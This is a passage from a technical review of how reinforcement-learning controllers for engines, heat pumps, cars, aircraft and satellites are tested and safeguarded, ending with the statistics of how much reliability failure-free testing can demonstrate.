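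Some of this improvement may have come from reduced exploration. The group shrank the random noise in 5 percent steps during training, and smaller noise pushes fewer commands over the limit even if the policy stays the same. Measuring the share without noise at each stage would have separated the effect of changes in the policy from the effect of reduced noise.

The reward levelled off after about 50,000 cycles, or 1.1 hours of running. Pauses for computation, misfires and occasional valve malfunctions extended the total time to about two hours. The mapping done to protect the training took more engine cycles than the training itself, which Bedei and colleagues call a key limitation of their method.

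They then compared the policy with a neural network trained on the same 68,000 cycles to calculate which commands should produce a desired combustion.

| Measure | RL policy | Comparison controller |
|---|---|---|
| Typical load error (root mean square) | 0.137 bar | 0.107 bar |
| Cycles above the pressure-rise limit | 19 | 330 |
| Average excess in those cycles, per degree | 0.61 bar | 1.18 bar |
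| Thermal efficiency | 30.2% | 28.8% |

The policy followed the load slightly less accurately than the comparison controller but violated the pressure limit far less often. At high load it delayed combustion, which slowed the pressure rise. The comparison controller aimed for the same combustion timing at every load and could not take the pressure limit into account. The result shows the benefit of building the limit into the controller's objective, but not that RL would outperform a conventional controller that also respected the limit, such as one using model predictive control, which calculates the likely effects of its commands in advance.

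The comparison was also short, with fewer than 1,000 cycles in the plotted run, or under 80 seconds of engine operation. If all the violations occurred in that run, the policy still exceeded the limit in about 2 percent of cycles.

Measurements like those used for the map can also train a plant model, so the policy never has to explore on the engine. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Control for Hydrogen Diesel Dual-Fuel Engines*, Sharma, Winkler and colleagues (2025) recorded 85,000 cycles on a real engine while varying its commands at random. They fitted a neural network to the data, trained policies on that network and then ran them on the engine. On unseen data, the network's typical error was below 4.6 percent for load, NOx, soot and pressure rise. A policy trained this way can still exploit the model's errors, as it can on a HIL rig. The safety limits were penalties in the reward,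 and the paper presents the engine results as curves without a count of violations. In later work, Winkler, Andert and colleagues (2025) combined RL with a predictive controller that keeps the engine within its limits.

### Switching the monitor off

Bedei and colleagues next wanted the engine to draw half its energy from ethanol. The existing policy drew less than a quarter, and reaching half required commands outside the mapped range, where the monitor had no limits. The group therefore switched the monitor off. To compensate, they reduced the initial exploration noise from 0.5 to 0.3 and relied on the policy changing gradually.

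Training continued for 120,000 cycles, or about 2.7 hours of running. The group tested the policy without exploration noise at the start, halfway through and at the end.

| Measure | Start | After 60,000 cycles | After 120,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-limit violations | 159 | 64 | 4 |
| Average excess, per degree | 0.74 bar | 0.59 bar | 0.23 bar |
| Typical load error | 0.139 bar | 0.224 bar | 0.237 bar |
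| Typical error in ethanol share | 35 points | 21 points | 4 points |

By the end, the policy nearly met the ethanol target with few pressure violations, but its load error had grown by 70 percent. The group concludes that it could switch off the monitor because the policy had first learned to behave safely under it.

The 159 violations at the start complicate that conclusion. According to the study, this run began with the policy from the first experiment, which had violated the limit only 19 times, but the study does not explain the difference. The two tests may have used different load profiles, or the monitor may have been correcting commands in the first test. When a policy is trained under a monitor, the monitor trims its excessive commands, which then take full effect once the monitor is removed.

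The change of fuel may also have made the pressure limit easier to meet. Ethanol has a higher octane number than the petrol used (106 against 96), so it is less likely to ignite by itself. That could slow the pressure rise but make misfires more likely, and the published results for this experiment do not include a misfire count.

Robot experiments give mixed evidence on whether a policy trained for safety still needs a filter when it runs on the real machine. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation under a safety filter, which corrects commands much as the engine monitor does. A real humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) tested a different humanoid, whose policy had also had safety-oriented training. Without a filter, that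 policy violated the robot's limits about 10 times a second. Adding one cut the rate to 0.8 times a second, and the same filter eliminated violations on a robot arm. Safety training can therefore leave many violations, and a filter may not prevent all of them.

### Late commands

The policy ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer that cannot guarantee when a calculation will finish. The monitor ran on a separate real-time control unit. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, an engine cycle takes 80 milliseconds, but most of that time is unavailable for computation because the sensors must first record the last combustion, and the valves and injectors must receive their commands before the next one.

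The group allowed 13 milliseconds for calculation, communication and safety checks, during which the crankshaft turns through 117 degrees. To start early enough, the control unit had to predict the last part of each pressure curve instead of measuring it. The Raspberry Pi usually responded within 3 milliseconds. The group allowed 9 milliseconds for this, which was enough in "over 99.9 %" of cycles.

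At 45,000 cycles an hour, that figure allows up to 45 late answers an hour. Bedei and colleagues leave these cases to the monitor as the final fallback. However, the monitor is designed to check commands, and the study does not specify which command the engine receives if none arrives. Repeating the previous command could be a poor choice just after the target load has changed. Nesti and colleagues' Simplex system has a separate backup controller for such cases.

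The ethanol experiment ran for 120,000 cycles with the monitor off, so up to 120 policy outputs could have been late. The study does not state how the control unit handled any late outputs. The group plans to reduce delays by running the policy directly on its newer control unit. This would also let it establish a worst-case execution time, which is impractical on the Raspberry Pi.

### A heat pump in a climate chamber

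Garg, Silvas and Willems (2026), of Eindhoven University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, took a more cautious approach with an electric car. In *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*, they used RL to tune the heat pump that cools the cabin. Heating and cooling can use up to 40 percent of the battery's energy, so an inefficient setting shortens the car's range.

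A heat pump in cooling mode absorbs heat from the cabin air and releases it outside. The refrigerant condenses to a liquid in the outer heat exchanger and then cools a little further. Subcooling is the number of degrees it cools below its condensing temperature. More subcooling allows each kilogram of refrigerant to absorb more heat, but it also raises the pressure, so the compressor has to do more work. Efficiency therefore peaks at an intermediate level of subcooling. If the pressure rises too high, it exceeds the system's operating limits.

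The policy chose only the target for subcooling, and conventional PID controllers adjusted the expansion valve to reach it. The researchers treated each choice as having no effect on later ones, which makes the learning problem much simpler than in engine control, where each combustion influences the next. After each choice, the system waited until subcooling had stayed within 1 kelvin of the target for two minutes, then averaged the efficiency over one minute.

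The search method comes from *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team. The search starts from a setting known to be safe, here 15 kelvin, and tries one setting on either side to find which direction raises the pressure. A statistical model then fits a curve to the measured efficiencies and estimates the curve's uncertainty at each setting. The next experiment tests the most uncertain setting among those that could still be the best.

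If that means moving beyond the settings already tested and towards the pressure limit, the method restricts the step to

step = ε / B

where ε is a constant and B is a barrier function, which grows as the pressure approaches its limit. With the values used in simulation, the step is 1 kelvin when B is 30 and less than 0.2 kelvin when B reaches 170, at which point the search stops. That leaves a margin of 1 bar (100 kilopascals) below the limit.

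The team tested the method on a car in a climate chamber under three sets of conditions. To check the results, they also measured efficiency and pressure at settings from 3 to 30 kelvin.

| Air temperature and humidity | Pressure limit | Setting found | Best setting | Setting at which pressure reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C, 10% | 1,900 kPa | 14.8 K | 14.4 K | 21.2 K |
| 35 °C, 10% | 2,100 kPa | 15.3 K | 14.4 K | 25.3 K |
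| 40 °C, 30% | 2,300 kPa | 15.15 K | 16 K | 24 K |

In each of the three cases, the search took seven or eight experiments, stayed below the pressure limit and ended within 2 percent of the best possible efficiency. The test was less demanding than these results suggest, because the search always started at 15 kelvin, within 1 kelvin of the best setting. In the second case, it ended further from the best setting than it started. The existing lookup table also came within 2 percent of the best efficiency in every case, and at 40 °C it was closer than the policy (0.44 percent away, compared with 1.3 percent).

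The safety mechanism was hardly tested either, because the best settings lay well inside the safe range. At 35 °C the search never went above 18.7 kelvin. The 2025 paper includes a harder case, but only in simulation. The best setting there was 24 °C of subcooling, and the pressure reached its limit at 25. The search stopped at 23.7 without a violation, whereas two methods that ignored the limit crossed it.

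Garg and colleagues estimate that their method cuts total calibration time by 69 percent, mainly because engineers no longer need to build a detailed plant model. But they set the parameters of their statistical model using the full sweep from 3 to 30 kelvin, in which they had already found the best setting and exceeded the pressure limits chosen for the tests. To save the claimed time on a new heat pump, engineers would have to choose those parameters without such a sweep.

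### How each safeguard could fail

The two safeguards rest on different knowledge of the machine.

| | Engine monitor | Heat-pump search |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Every combustion cycle | Before each new setting, minutes apart |
| What engineers must know | Safe starting commands, both limits and a map of where commands cross them | A safe starting setting, the pressure limit and that pressure changes in one direction with the setting |
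| Response near the limit | Moves the command back to the limit | Takes smaller steps, then stops |
| Source of safety information | Measurements made before training | Pressure measured during the search |

The engine monitor can fail if its map no longer matches the engine's behavior. The group mapped the limits with the coolant at 90 °C, the oil at 105 °C and the intake air at 50 °C. With colder air or a worn injector, a command inside the mapped range could cause a misfire or raise the pressure too quickly. The monitor would still allow that command because nothing updates the map during operation. The method also assumes that every command between the starting point and the limit is safe, so it could miss an isolated group of dangerous commands within that range.

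The heat-pump search would adapt better to a gradual change. If dirt on the outer heat exchanger raised the pressure, the search would measure the rise and take smaller steps. But it depends more on its starting point. With a failed fan, even the starting setting of 15 kelvin might exceed the pressure limit, and the method has no safer setting to begin from. It also averages its measurements after the system has settled, so a brief pressure peak between settings would not affect the size of the next step. The method monitors only one limit, and the car's existing safety software continued to control the compressor's outlet temperature and keep liquid refrigerant out of the compressor.

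Both approaches depend on their pressure sensors. On the engine, the cylinder-pressure signal helps determine the policy's inputs, the reward, the map and the count of violations. If the sensor underestimated every pressure rise, the policy could learn harmful commands while the results showed no violations. A limit that does not use the same sensor would reduce this risk.

*Real-Time Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Force Control* (2023) describes a robot actuator with six safety mechanisms, including limits on the joint's position. These limits no longer match the real joint if the position sensor loses its calibration. The power supply separately limits the motor current to 1.5 amperes, and an emergency switch can cut the power, both without relying on the position reading.

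### What a test bench adds and leaves out

A test bench can reveal effects that nobody included in the plant model. The ethanol injector in the Aachen engine delivers nothing when commanded to open for less than 0.08 milliseconds, and at 0.08 milliseconds the amount jumps to the injector's minimum dose. The comparison controller injected more petrol to compensate when the ethanol stopped, but the policy compensated less well and missed the load target at some settings. A HIL rig would show this weakness only if its injector model included the same jump.

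Real combustion also varies from cycle to cycle, even when the commands stay the same. The mean-value engine model in the EGR study could not have shown whether one cycle in fifty exceeded a pressure-rise limit. Bedei and colleagues measured this directly on the bench.

Dangerous faults could destroy a real engine, so a HIL rig is more suitable than a bench for testing the response to them. Engineers can use the bench to check whether the plant model is accurate in normal operation.

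Neither experiment lasted long enough to reveal much about wear. The engine policy trained for a few hours, whereas a car engine has to work for years while deposits build up and seals and valves age. Each experiment also used a single machine, so the results do not show how well the policy or its safeguard would work on other machines of the same type, which differ slightly. Neither study reports repeated training runs, although the powertrain vibration study does.

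Rare conditions are also missing, because a laboratory holds temperature, humidity and other conditions constant so that engineers can compare results. The engine ran at 1,500 revolutions per minute, and the car's cooling system ran at only three steady operating points. Cold starts, sudden changes of speed and combinations of minor faults occurred only by chance.

Versmissen, Vlaswinkel and Willems (2026) note that the time and cost of engine calibration rise steeply when engineers try to map the complete operating range. The same is true of safety maps. If the Aachen map took 1.5 hours for one engine speed and one set of temperatures, repeating it on the bench for ten speeds and five sets of temperatures would take 75 hours, and the results would still cover only a single new engine. Garg and colleagues plan to investigate learning on the road, where the weather and the driver would change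 the conditions during the search.

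## Field trials on roads, in aircraft and in orbit

Engineers cannot hold conditions constant on a road, in the air or in orbit as they can in a laboratory. Traffic, weather and imperfect actuators affect the controller together, in unplanned combinations. A field trial can therefore reveal a wrong assumption shared by the simulation, the rig and the bench. It can also endanger the machine and sometimes bystanders, so research teams have kept their trials short and closely supervised.

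### From the rig to the car

The Aachen group has extended its training method to a real car. In *Methodology for Real-World Automated Function Development*, Badalian, Picerno and colleagues (2025) describe training that starts in simulation, moves to a HIL rig and ends in a vehicle, with LExCI running it throughout. They name safety concerns, real-time constraints and established software toolchains as the main obstacles to RL in vehicles. They report that RL found strategies that outperformed conventional controllers in realistic scenarios.

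A simulated engine on a rig can wait while the workstation updates the network, but the engine in a moving car needs commands continuously. Kampmeier and colleagues cite the vehicle work for this point, and the small computer they placed beside the ECU runs the policy without interruption. It also communicates with the ECU directly, which cuts delays by up to 95 percent compared with the earlier arrangement, in which signals passed through calibration software.

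Errors in an engine model can still affect a policy trained in a car. In Kampmeier and colleagues' set-up, the ECU supplied the NOx and soot values for the reward. If a road trial did the same and the ECU calculated soot instead of measuring it, the policy could learn to exploit errors in that calculation.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

In the week of 14 November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium sent about 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The consortium wanted the cars to dampen stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic halts and restarts for no apparent reason, wasting fuel.

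Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe the RL controllers. In the training simulation, a leading car replayed a speed recording from the same motorway. One controlled car followed, with 24 simulated human drivers behind it. Each simulated driver accelerated according to

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car in front and s* the gap the driver wants at that moment. The constants a and δ set how briskly the driver accelerates. When the gap is shorter than the driver wants, the last term exceeds 1 and the car brakes. Random noise in the acceleration set off the waves. For evaluation, the team lined up eight such groups, or 200 cars.

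The simulated drivers also followed rules that kept their acceleration within bounds and avoided collisions. These rules are reasonable for studying traffic flow, but they make the simulation weak evidence of how the policy would cope with a driver who brakes too late. Before the large trial, researchers had driven in real motorway traffic with a controller trained on recorded trajectories, according to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024).

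The team built two types of RL controller. One commanded acceleration, and the other worked through adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car in front. A central server sent the cars target speeds based on traffic data about three minutes old. A car at 60 km/h covers three kilometres in that time.

Several limits reduced the risk. The automation controlled only speed, so the driver still had to steer, and as a level 2 system it required the driver's constant supervision. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the consortium planned the experiment for several months, trained more than 150 drivers and sent them along two fixed routes. *Experimental Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Automated Vehicle Controller* (Gunter, Bunting and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test in which several of the researchers ran an RL vehicle controller under a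 mathematical safety filter.

The site had unusually good measurement equipment. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), which covers a later use of RL on the same motorway, describes 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of road, with software that reconstructs each vehicle's path. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley researchers' account, reports energy savings of 15 to 20 percent around the controlled cars.

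The saving may not be due to RL alone, because the consortium also tested controllers based on mathematical models during the week. Energy use is also a poor indicator of safety. A safety argument would require evidence of how often drivers took over and what would have happened if they had not. Even if all 100 cars had driven for four hours every morning, the trial would have produced only 2,000 vehicle-hours, on one stretch of road in one week.

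In *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Based Autonomous Driving Function Development and Evaluation Methodology*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) object to development on public roads because other drivers have not chosen to take part. They propose placing a real vehicle in a virtual environment instead.

### Learning during flight

The policies on Interstate 24 were trained in simulation. A controller that keeps learning in service is harder to assess because its behaviour can change after the test. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of such a controller on a Cessna Citation II, a business jet used for research. The controller was intended to adapt after an unforeseen fault.

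The controller starts without a model of the aircraft. It moves the control surfaces in a fixed pattern for about 20 seconds and estimates how the aircraft responds:

next change in motion = F × last change in motion + G × change in control surfaces

The controller updates F and G 1,000 times a second and uses them to learn which control-surface movements will keep future errors small. If it estimates G with the wrong sign, it moves the elevator the wrong way.

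Before the flights, the team searched in simulation for the combination of errors in weight distribution and aerodynamics that made the controller perform worst, then tuned it against that case. They planned HIL tests but had to skip them because the aircraft model was not available in a form compatible with the flight software. On the ground, they connected the controller to the real aircraft and sent test commands to the aircraft's actuators. Engineers monitored critical data live during the flights.

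| Campaign | Trials | Trials that did not meet the specification |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 |

In two of the November failures, the controller had learned an inverted model of the aircraft. Both December failures occurred in the only trials that extended the flaps to 40 degrees and retracted them while the controller was active. Flap changes to 15 degrees caused no failures.

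The team used the flaps and landing gear as substitutes for faults, since they also alter how an aircraft responds. It did not test engine failure or formally assess the response to turbulence. The first successful trial lasted about 100 seconds. If the others were about as long, all 36 trials add up to about an hour of flight.

### The loss of an X-15 in 1967

Konatala and colleagues trace self-learning flight control back to the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft of the 1960s. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller that adjusted its own gains, which determine how strongly it reacts to an error. The controller followed a fixed rule, raising the gains until a small oscillation appeared and then lowering them. This was not RL, because the controller had no reward and no trained policy.

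That aircraft broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The accident board found several causes, beginning with an electrical disturbance early in the flight that degraded the control system and added to his workload. Adams then let the aircraft drift off its heading, which the board attributed to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. The aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin, but the adaptive controller went into an oscillation that prevented it from reducing its gains as the air grew denser, and the aircraft broke apart under the loads.

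None of the aircraft's 64 earlier flights had included a hypersonic spin, so they had not shown what the controller would do after one. An RL controller that adapts in flight could have a similar weakness if its learning rule relies on signals that become misleading in an extreme state.

### The Würzburg satellite

In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. The controller ran on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched in January 2025, which the University of Würzburg developed with the Technical University of Berlin.

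The policy controls three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite in one direction by spinning up in the other. Its 39 inputs cover two consecutive states and the last command, which together indicate how the satellite is responding. The network has three hidden layers of 64 units and takes about 38 milliseconds of each one-second control cycle on the satellite's 40-megahertz processor.

The researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation. To make the policy less dependent on exact values, they varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15 percent and changed how well the satellite compensated for its magnetic disturbance. They also added sensor noise measured on a ground model of the satellite in a vacuum chamber.

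A run-time monitor called the Safety Cage ran alongside the policy and was set to switch it off if the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis or a wheel exceeded its speed limit. The team's failure analysis had identified fast rotation as a main danger because it strains the antennas and disrupts communication and solar power. With the policy off, InnoCube drifts, which is safe because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles. A car in traffic has no equally harmless fallback. The team also limited each experiment to 15 minutes.

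The first manoeuvre took place on 30 October 2025. After 114 seconds, the satellite was within 1 degree of its target on all three axes, and it stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording. The researchers had trained this policy without the rotation limit. For later tests, they trained it further with a penalty on rotation above 10 degrees per second, half the monitor's limit.

In December, the team ran a series of seven manoeuvres, the last six of them identical 120-degree turns. They repeated the series with InnoCube's conventional controller. The table shows how long each controller took to bring all three axes within 1 degree of the target and keep them there for at least 15 seconds.

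| Turn | Policy in simulation | Policy in orbit | Conventional controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 s | 92 s | Not reached |
| 3 | 38 s | 66 s | 66 s |
| 4 | 36 s | 44 s | Not reached |
| 5 | 38 s | 96 s | 72 s |
| 6 | 38 s | 74 s | 74 s |
| 7 | 36 s | 44 s | Not reached |

The policy took an average of 69 seconds in orbit, compared with 37 in simulation, and its times varied far more. The wheels probably caused much of this difference. They sometimes failed to respond to commands near zero speed, and could take up to 20 seconds to start responding after being switched on. The simulation included neither effect. A HIL test with the real wheels might have revealed both before launch.

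Across this series and another with six varied turns, the policy reached the 1-degree target in all 13 manoeuvres and the conventional controller in five. However, the conventional controller's designers only needed it to point the satellite to within 17 degrees and had not tuned it for high performance. Djebko and colleagues present it as a reference, not a direct competitor. In the identical turns where it reached the target, it was about as fast as the policy.

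The accuracy figures also depend on the satellite's gyroscopes. InnoCube has no star tracker to measure its orientation precisely, so the researchers calculated orientation by adding up the rotation the gyroscopes measured. If a gyroscope had a constant error, the satellite could slowly turn away from its target while the data still showed it on target.

The Safety Cage never intervened, which shows that the policy stayed within the limits during the experiments. The experiments therefore did not test in orbit whether the cage would stop a policy that exceeded them. The five policy experiments shown in the paper can have lasted no more than about 75 minutes in total.

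### Staged testing for another satellite

Hobbs and colleagues also tested an RL policy in orbit, after processor and hardware tests on the ground. Most of the team work at The Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, and their controller grew out of a US Air Force Research Laboratory research programme. They describe a "trust gap", in which operators do not trust autonomous systems enough to test them extensively, and trust cannot grow without that testing.

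Their framework moves from simple to detailed simulation, then to processor and hardware tests, robotic emulation and finally flight. In robotic emulation, robot arms or low-friction platforms reproduce a spacecraft's motion so engineers can test its sensors under real disturbances. The team skipped this stage because their policy did not process images. The policy chose target orientations for a small satellite that had to point a sensor in a required direction while keeping it away from the Sun.

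The paper names only two problems, in the calculation and timing of commands, and both emerged in the processor tests rather than the HIL runs. The team had not yet simulated faulty sensors or actuators on the HIL rig. The results therefore support including a processor stage but provide little evidence of what the HIL stage added.

In orbit, the sensor had to stay within 30 degrees of the mission direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun came closer to the mission direction, the policy turned the sensor away. After about 1,250 seconds, the sensor was more than 30 degrees from the mission direction, though still at least 45 degrees from the Sun. No controller can meet both requirements when the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the mission direction, so a missed requirement does not always mean the policy is faulty.

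The team also tested a program that uses the network's internal signals to predict whether the policy will meet its requirements. The predicted outcome began to worsen at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the policy missed the pointing requirement. One correct warning is encouraging, but it does not show how often the program would raise false alarms or miss a failure. The team left the safety filter's results to later work.

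The ground tests matched the flight closely, with the satellite's orientation usually differing by less than 5 degrees. The largest differences appeared as the satellite settled after large turns. InnoCube also differed from its simulation mainly in how long it took to settle. The team ran the comparisons between ground tests and flight afterward, using the flight's actual starting conditions, so the close match shows that the models were accurate but not that the team could have predicted the flight.

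### Supervision, selection and missing failures

Supervision makes a clean safety record harder to interpret. If a driver brakes before a policy's mistake becomes dangerous, the trial records no collision, but that result reflects the policy and the driver together and cannot support a claim about the policy alone. Researchers could partly address this by reporting every takeover and replaying each one in simulation to estimate what the policy would have done.

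Hobbs and colleagues suggest that early spacecraft experiments focused on attitude control because it is easier to train and safer to test than controlling the spacecraft's path. Success at pointing a satellite is therefore weak evidence that a learned controller can dock safely, since a docking error could cause a collision. The Nashville trial likewise tested speed control on a motorway, so its results have little bearing on steering or city traffic.

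Published trials probably also overstate how often field tests succeed, because teams whose planned tests don't happen have less to publish. Djebko and colleagues mention an earlier European project, HOPAS, that aimed to test an RL-based controller in orbit but ran the complete control loop only in simulation and on the ground. Konatala and colleagues list all 36 trials, which is more useful than reporting only the successful ones because the failures show which changes disrupted the controller. Even without these problems, a few hours without an accident would not establish a low failure rate.

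### Use in series production

None of these studies documents a safety-critical product in series production that runs an RL policy. Kampmeier and colleagues consider neural networks hard to use in production vehicles because engineers cannot fully explain their behaviour. *The Reward Principle*, from the automotive engineering company IAV, presents networks fit for series production as a goal of the company's RL work on boost-pressure control. In aviation, Konatala and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration has not certified any adaptive flight controller for use in national airspace.

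Such a product may still exist, since manufacturers rarely publish the details of their control software. RL could also reach production unnoticed. If a manufacturer used Kampmeier and colleagues' method, the car would contain an ordinary lookup table, and an outside inspector could not tell from the table alone that RL had helped set its values.

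## How much reliability failure-free testing can demonstrate

The published policy experiments on the InnoCube satellite lasted at most about 75 minutes, and the run-time monitor never intervened. A short calculation shows how tightly a failure-free run of a given length bounds the failure rate.

### The 3/T bound

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour, and a failure in one hour makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely. "Failure" can mean any event the developer defines in advance, such as a stall. The probability of getting through T hours without one is

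P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T

This is the 95 percent upper limit. If the true rate were higher, the test would have had less than a 5 percent chance of ending without a failure. The probability that the rate is below the limit is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on how reliable the controller was likely to be before the test. For InnoCube's 75 minutes, the limit is 2.4 failures per hour, so the record is still consistent with an average of one failure every 25 minutes.

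A HIL rig runs only in real time. The Aachen policy that trained entirely on the rig needed 189 hours to reach its best reward. If the group had instead spent those hours testing a finished policy and seen no failure, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.016 per hour, or one failure in 63 hours, which is about two months of driving at an hour a day.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one rig, day and night |
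|---|---|---|
| 1 in 63 hours | 189 | 8 days |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/T, so the required test time rises from 30,000 hours to 47,000. Counting decisions instead of hours doesn't lower the limit. The EGR policy acts every 0.2 seconds and would make 3.4 million decisions in 189 hours. If none failed, the limit on the failure rate would be 3 in 3.4 million decisions, which at 18,000 decisions an hour is again 0.016 per hour.

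### Repeated drives, different conditions and retraining

The formula treats every hour as a fresh sample of the conditions in service, which a rig that repeats one test cycle doesn't provide. The WLTC lasts 30 minutes, so 189 hours would hold 378 runs. With the same simulated car and a deterministic policy, the runs would differ only through small variations in the valves and signals. If 378 independently chosen drives passed without a failure, the upper limit on the probability of failure would be 0.8 percent per drive, but it is 95 percent if the 378 repeats amount to a single drive.

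Varied drives can be correlated too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of an autonomous car that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. If failures cluster, a long stretch without any may only mean that the difficult conditions never arose. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation can lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

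The strength of the claim also depends on how closely the test matches the mix of conditions in real driving. Suppose cold starts make up 10 percent of driving but only 1 percent of the test. Then only 300 of 30,000 failure-free hours involve cold starts, and the failure rate in those conditions could be as high as 3/300, or one per 100 hours. Since cold starts make up a tenth of driving, they alone could cause one failure per 1,000 hours of driving, so the test supports a claim ten times weaker than the formula gives. A test with no cold starts sets no limit on failures during them, and the same is true of engine behaviour that the plant model leaves out.

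Retraining a controller resets its count of failure-free tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. An engineer who changes one line of conventional code can argue that the rest behaves as before, but that argument is much harder to make for a retrained network. For a controller that keeps learning in service, like the one on the Cessna, developers would have to test the learning rule itself and count each whole flight, with its own course of learning, as one test.

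### The infeasibility arguments of 1993

Two papers argue that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

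In one program, extrapolating from a record of bug fixes did not shorten the required testing to a practical length. The failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach its reliability target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. Tests can run faster than real time for a system that receives one input a month, but there is little room to speed up tests of a flight controller, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

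Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 189 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 189 without failure, and a less than 2 percent chance of running another 10,000. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion hours of failure-free testing first. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million must essentially believe, before testing starts, that the system will last a million hours.

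Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could make the system. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards. This problem is more severe when a policy is retrained after a failure, because the change isn't confined to the faulty behaviour.

Both papers argue that testing cannot show that software is very reliable, even if it is. The argument has held up well because it is based on arithmetic, and it is no weaker for learned controllers. Later replies either bring in other evidence or relax the failure rate that testing has to demonstrate.

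### Prior evidence

Bayesian inference combines test results with what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand, the prior. A complete prior would assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε. The method then finds the prior consistent with that statement that gives the least favourable answer. Rewritten for rig hours, the confidence that the rate is below p after T clean hours is at least

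θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

In the worst case behind the formula, the controller either only just meets its goal or narrowly misses the claim p. In the second case, failures are as rare as they can be while the claim is still false.

For a claim of one failure in 10,000 hours and a goal of one in a million, 95 percent confidence requires these test times:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Failure-free rig hours needed |
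|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, the confidence comes entirely from the prior. Strong prior evidence can therefore save most of the testing for a modest claim, but an extreme claim still needs an impractical amount. With 90 percent prior confidence in a goal a hundred times better than the claim, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes about 86,000 years on one rig. Zhao and colleagues' own example concerns fatal accidents in autonomous cars. Showing that such a car is as safe as a human driver takes 275 million miles without a fatality under the classical calculation. Their method requires 69 million with 90 percent prior confidence and 476 million with 10 percent.

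The 90 percent figure is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. Without other knowledge, the expected probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90 percent after eight successes. Learned controllers have no such published record in series production. Zhao and colleagues would base the prior mainly on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods.

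Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that the least favourable prior depends on the claim, so a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be for another. An assessor who derives the prior for an upper limit on the failure rate, then reuses it to predict reliability over the next 1,000 hours, may get an optimistic answer.

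Bayesian methods can also use tests of an earlier version as partial evidence for a new one. Suppose version A of a car has driven the 69 million miles, and the assessor is 99 percent confident that version B is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate that B then needs 19 million miles of its own. At 80 percent confidence it needs 170 million, more than A did, because the assessor is less sure that B is no worse than A than they were about A's design.

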